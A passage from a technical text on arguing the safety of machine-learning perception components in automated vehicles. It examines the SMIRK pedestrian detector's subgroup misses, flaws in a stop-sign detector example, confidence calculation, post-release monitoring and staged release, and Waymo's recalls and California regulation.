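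The monitor is necessary to meet the limit on false positives. Within 80 metres it removes 307 false positives but adds 2,762 misses, about nine for each false positive removed. The team had a reason to favour this trade-off, since a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses but can hardly counteract needless emergency braking. The results by subgroup show which pedestrians the added misses affect.

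| Group | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| People cut off by the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

Nearly all the missed children are more than 80 metres away, outside the range the requirements cover. The missed men are a more serious problem. The additional misses caused by the monitor all occur within 50 metres, and 92 per cent of them are of men. The three pedestrian figures in the verification data walk through the same scenarios, so each accounts for about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. The component therefore misses about 9 per cent of the men at close range, which exceeds the limit of 7 per cent. This does not show in the pooled miss rate of 3.2 per cent, and the paper names children as the most troublesome group.

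"Men" here means one computer-generated construction worker. The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team used different ones for training, internal tests and verification so that the detector would not be tested on a figure it had already seen. But the 202,712 verification images of pedestrians show only a woman in business clothes, a child and the worker, so they are a sample of just three for how people look. The three figures in the training data all wore ordinary clothes, so the monitor probably rejected the worker because his outfit was unfamiliar. In operation, the monitor keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single mistake can prevent the car from braking at all.

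The team also tested the whole system. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK did not brake for the 13 moving objects, such as cones and cubes. It passed again when the team randomly varied the settings by up to 10 per cent. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of encounters, 25 successes would support only an upper bound of 11 per cent on the rate of failing to brake. The worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios. If SMIRK ignored 9 per cent of such workers, it would still have a 69 per cent chance of braking in all four.

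The paper discloses other limits. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, the simulated roads contained hardly anything that the detector could mistake for a person, and the monitor was too unreliable to use within 10 metres. The team warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The case's main merit is that the team published its code, data and detailed tables. Without them, nobody outside the project could have found the problem with the worker.

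### A detector for stop signs

Hawkins wrote a shorter example for BSI, the British standards body, about a component that recognises traffic signs. The component must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres of the sign, rarely report one that isn't there, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins replaces these three requirements with a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and says developers must justify this threshold.

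The threshold does not guarantee the first requirement. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, but it misses 10 per cent of the signs, twice as many as the requirement permits. Hawkins's proposed check for the position requirement also tests the wrong implication. Developers must show that a box too inaccurate for the precision threshold also violates the limit of 1.2 metres. For safety, they need to show the converse, that a position error of more than 1.2 metres always makes the component fall below the threshold.

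The written data requirements are demanding. Hawkins lists six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four values each, and asks for samples of every viable combination. The 1,728 combinations make 74,304 cases across the 43 classes of sign, more than the roughly 52,000 images in the data set. In the robustness test, the chosen model keeps its precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze scale is artificial, and Agnihotri and colleagues found that artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, so developers would have to test in real fog as well. The example is useful for its intended purpose of showing which document supports which claim, but a developer should not copy its numbers.

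### Looking for reasons why the claim is false

People who write a safety case look for evidence that supports it, and they tend to find it. Reviewers can correct for this by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. A defeater can contradict the claim directly, as the construction worker example does for the claim that SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance. It can discredit the evidence, for example by showing that labels are wrong. It can also show that the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound, as with the detector that has a precision of 0.90 and misses one stop sign in ten.

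Version 3 of the GSN standard allows "dialectic" arguments, in which the diagram includes challenges as well as support. An assessor of SMIRK could attach the counter-claim "the monitor rejects people in work clothes" to the goal about appearance, with the subgroup results as its evidence. The developers would then have to answer it, perhaps by retraining the monitor on more kinds of clothing and testing it on new figures, or by deriving a looser limit from the risk of a collision. Excluding road workers from the operating conditions would be a poor answer, because the car could still encounter them. If no answer is good enough, the counter-claim stays in the diagram, where whoever decides on the release can see it.

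Such a challenge is more likely to come from someone with no stake in the result. For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification tests, but they belonged to the same project. Three of the paper's authors decided that key system tests had passed. An assessor can find a mistake like the mismatch between the limits of 1 and 3 per cent in an afternoon by comparing each requirement with its test.

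SMIRK's reviewers also estimated how many problems they had missed. They inspected the specifications separately and then compared their findings, using a technique biologists developed to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's problems, so 15 is probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. If some problems are hard for everyone to notice, the true number is higher, so the method gives little information about weaknesses that none of the reviewers has thought of.

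Some signs of a weak case are visible without any new test:

| Evidence | Sign of a weak case | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | A failure rate without an upper bound | The numbers of failures and of independent tests |
| Direct measurement | A test limit looser than the requirement | A reason for the change, dated before the test |
| Insufficiencies | A threshold without a derivation | A calculation from the tolerable failure rate |
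| Insufficiencies | A list of weaknesses without an argument that it is complete | The rate of failures that the list does not explain |
| Insufficiencies | Only pooled results | Results for each group against the same limit |
| Operation-time measures | The errors that a monitor catches, without those it causes | Both counts on the same inputs |
| Design-time measures | A description of the training data in place of a result | The failure rate before and after the change |

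A case with several of these signs may still describe a safe component. The assessor just has no way to know.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

Engineers disagree about whether an argument should end with a number for confidence in its top claim. Sabsch and Gauerhof (2026) point out that GSN has no rules for calculating this number and propose rules based on subjective logic that cover every element of a GSN diagram.

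One reason in favour is that a calculation exposes ambiguities. Suppose an assessor has 90 per cent confidence in the failure-rate branch of the small argument above and 90 per cent in the branch about causes. If the branches are independent, the confidence in Goal 1 is 81 per cent when it needs both branches and 99 per cent when either is enough. The arrows look the same in both cases, so two readers could interpret the argument very differently if the strategy didn't state that either branch is enough. The calculation also raises the question of whether the branches are independent, since Goals 2 and 4 rely on the same 40,000 encounters and both branches assume the same operational profile. If the branches are either both sound or both unsound, the confidence is 90 per cent rather than 99.

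One objection to these confidence figures is that they are judgements, like the prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference. The result can also depend on how finely the writer divides the argument. Confidence in a claim drops from 95 per cent to about 60 per cent if the writer splits it into ten independent parts and assigns 95 per cent to each, so the method rewards vagueness. Defenders can reply that the original 95 per cent was too high and that the split revealed this. That is sometimes true, but an assessor can't tell when from the numbers alone.

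A more serious objection is that a single figure can hide a defeater. When an assessor discovers that SMIRK misses 9 per cent of construction workers at close range, they should reject the claim about appearance until someone has dealt with the problem, rather than lower the confidence in the top claim by a few points. Calculated confidence is therefore most useful during development, for finding out which doubt matters most. The decision to release the component should rest on the statistical bounds, where these exist, and on the unanswered counter-claims.

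## Keeping the argument valid after release

After release, developers can observe the component on far more inputs than any test could supply. The robotaxi company Waymo, for example, was driving about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. A hazard that arises once in 10 million miles has a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in 50,000 miles of testing, but a fleet driving two million miles a week would encounter it about every five weeks.

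These miles give direct measurement more trials from the real operational profile, and they show the argument from insufficiencies triggering conditions that nobody had listed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Another recall that year followed a collision at an intersection, in circumstances few engineers would have listed in advance. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed a police officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer.

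### Shadow mode

Developers can collect some of this experience before the component controls anything. In shadow mode, a source of evidence for CUBICS, a human driver or an older version of the software drives while the car only records the new component's outputs, so nobody gets hurt if the component misses a pedestrian.

Shadow mode works better for a detector than for a component that decides how to drive. The detector's output doesn't change who is standing at the kerb, so the developers can check it against the recording. A planning component's decisions would have changed the events that followed, so the developers have to work out what would have happened, as they do for a monitor that overrules the car's manoeuvres.

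### Counting misses without labels

Recordings from the field come without labels, and the detector's output does not show which pedestrians it missed. Developers can use another sensor to look for misses. If the lidar confirms 10,000 pedestrians in a month and the camera detector reported 9,950 of them, the miss rate seems to be 0.5 per cent. But if parked vans hid another 30 people from both sensors, the camera missed 80 of 10,030, or 0.8 per cent.

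Developers can also find late detections by tracing people back through the recordings. If the detector first reports someone at 12 metres, developers can count the earlier images in which it should have reported that person. This does not reveal people the detector never found. Sudden braking and driver interventions reveal some of them, mostly where the miss nearly caused a collision. Developers therefore still have to label a random sample of recordings, and the formula for test size applies to that sample as it did before release.

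Regulators have a similar problem, because they hear of only some incidents. After a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in 2025, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because the fleet had driven so many miles.

### Safety performance indicators

Developers don't have to wait for failures to find out that their argument no longer holds. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. For the failure budget set out earlier, useful indicators would include:

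| Claim in the safety case | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Hidden legs occur in at most 5 per cent of encounters | Share of such encounters in a labelled sample |
| The lens is dirty in at most 2 per cent of encounters | Share of encounters with dirt on the lens |
| Unlisted causes produce failures in at most 0.10 per cent of encounters | Failures in the sample that no listed weakness explains |

Suppose the share of encounters with hidden legs rises from 5 to 8 per cent. If the detector fails in these encounters at the permitted rate of 4 per cent, their contribution to the overall failure rate grows from 0.20 to 0.32 percentage points. The overall rate then rises from 0.60 to 0.72 per cent, which is above the limit. The developers would need about 38,000 labelled encounters to have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the higher failure rate, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They would need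 about 550 to notice the higher share of hidden legs equally reliably. People have to label these encounters, because the detector misses some of the pedestrians being counted.

An indicator helps only if someone has decided beforehand what to do when it crosses its threshold. In this case, the developers could keep the car out of districts with many parked cars until they have improved the detector.

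### Staged release

In a staged release, the developers start with a few cars in easy conditions and expand the service as long as nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) examines how much confidence this approach justifies.

The calculation can use conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an assessor believes with probability $T$ that the system never fails, and it has handled $n$ encounters without a failure. For a next stage of $m$ encounters, the probability of at least one failure is at most

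$$\max_p \; \frac{(1-T)(1-p)^n\left[1-(1-p)^m\right]}{T+(1-T)(1-p)^n}$$

As in the earlier example with 747 tests, the worst case is a moderate failure rate $p$. For $T = 0.9$, the bounds are:

| Size of the next stage | Highest probability of a failure in it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the experience so far | 0.4% |
| As large as the experience so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times the experience so far | 7.3% |

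The bound depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $n$, so it is the same for going from 1,000 encounters to 2,000 as for going from one million to two million. This supports the common practice of expanding in proportion to past experience.

The calculation assumes that the next stage resembles the previous ones. If a fleet has driven only by day, $n$ is zero for driving at night. The calculation also starts from the belief that the system might never fail, so it suits claims about a pedestrian detector less well than claims about fatal collisions of the whole car during a limited period of service.

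### Retraining and earlier evidence

Retraining can change a model's output on any input. If the developers add images of wheelchair users to the training data, the detector may find more wheelchair users but miss more cyclists, so the old test results no longer describe it.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, documents a side effect of this kind in a whole driving system. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from getting in the way of buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The change to the predictions had undermined earlier evidence about the bus feature.

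The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September, so the earlier, limited stage had not revealed the problem. Waymo found that incident through field monitoring and installed a correction in steps between 5 and 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the reported school-bus incidents came after it. The later incidents may have other causes, which NHTSA also wants to identify.

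Old results can still count if the developers show how the new version differs from the old one. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the old version met its target and 95 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, the confidence that the new version meets the target is at least 90 per cent. The second judgement needs its own evidence, and the developers can get it by running both versions on the same recordings:

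$$\lambda_{\text{new}} \le \lambda_{\text{old}} + \Pr(\text{new version fails and old version succeeds})$$

Suppose the old version is the detector with 200 failures in 40,000 encounters. The developers run both versions on 100,000 recorded encounters that they did not use for retraining. The outputs differ in 400 encounters, and in 10 of those only the new version fails. With 97.5 per cent confidence for each bound, the old failure rate is at most 0.57 per cent and the rate of newly introduced failures is at most 0.02 per cent. Adding the bounds shows, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that the new version's failure rate is at most 0.59 per cent, which meets the limit of 0.6 per cent. The developers only had to label the 400 encounters where the outputs differ. They can ignore people whom both versions miss, because the old failure rate already includes them.

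This works only if both sets of encounters still resemble those in operation. If the surroundings change but the component does not, the developers can often keep the failure rate for each situation and update how often each one occurs. They need new tests for anything that did not exist before, such as a new type of scooter.

### Waymo on streets and freeways

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The American insurers' research institute IIHS counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million miles. It reached the same overall conclusion in its summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

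These figures describe the whole vehicle. Nobody can derive a detector's failure rate from them, because a missed pedestrian does not always lead to a crash.

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo does pool data across software releases, but a single release can collect enough miles to show an improvement in injury crashes. At two million miles a week, a release in service for six weeks collects 12 million miles. Human drivers would have about 45 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars, at their average rate, would have about 8. For serious injuries, the expected human number is only 2.5, so even a release with none would be weak evidence of improvement. Waymo does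 not yet have enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

The reduction also varies by city. It is 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because the human crash rate is much higher in San Francisco. The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them.

A specific weakness appeared on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The 13 incidents happened on only three days. Cars with the same software can fail one after another at the same closure, so the incidents should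 not count as 13 independent failures.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its reason, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, was an "imminent hazard to public safety" from the cars' repeated entries into zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

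Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents, so its crash rate could not have reflected them. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. Even if the incidents were independent, they would support only an upper bound of 24 per cent on the chance that entering a closed lane leads to a collision. The ban is therefore compatible with the good record on city streets, where the cars may still drive. The school-bus problem shows that a low crash rate is not enough evidence of safety on those streets either. When Waymo filed the recall, it knew of 12 police citations but reported no collisions from the problem.

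### Rules for monitoring in service

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises rules that the state adopted in April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. Before commercial service, a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a structured safety case. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver has an 83 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The required mileage is therefore weak evidence of safety, and much depends on the safety case and on monitoring after release.

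The rules require companies to report collisions, miles driven, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Police can also send the company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The DMV can respond by limiting the size of the fleet or where, how fast and in what weather it drives.

A federal order separately requires operators to report crashes. According to Waymo, the order covers any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It doesn't cover a car that enters a closed lane without touching anything, and if the car doesn't brake hard or get stuck, the event may not appear in California's other categories either. Police notices can capture some of these events, but only if an officer sees the car.

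ISO 21448, a voluntary standard, goes further and calls for developers to set up, before release, a process for finding new triggering conditions and insufficiencies in the field. The categories in California's summary mostly describe the vehicle, so a company could report on all of them without measuring how many pedestrians its detector misses.
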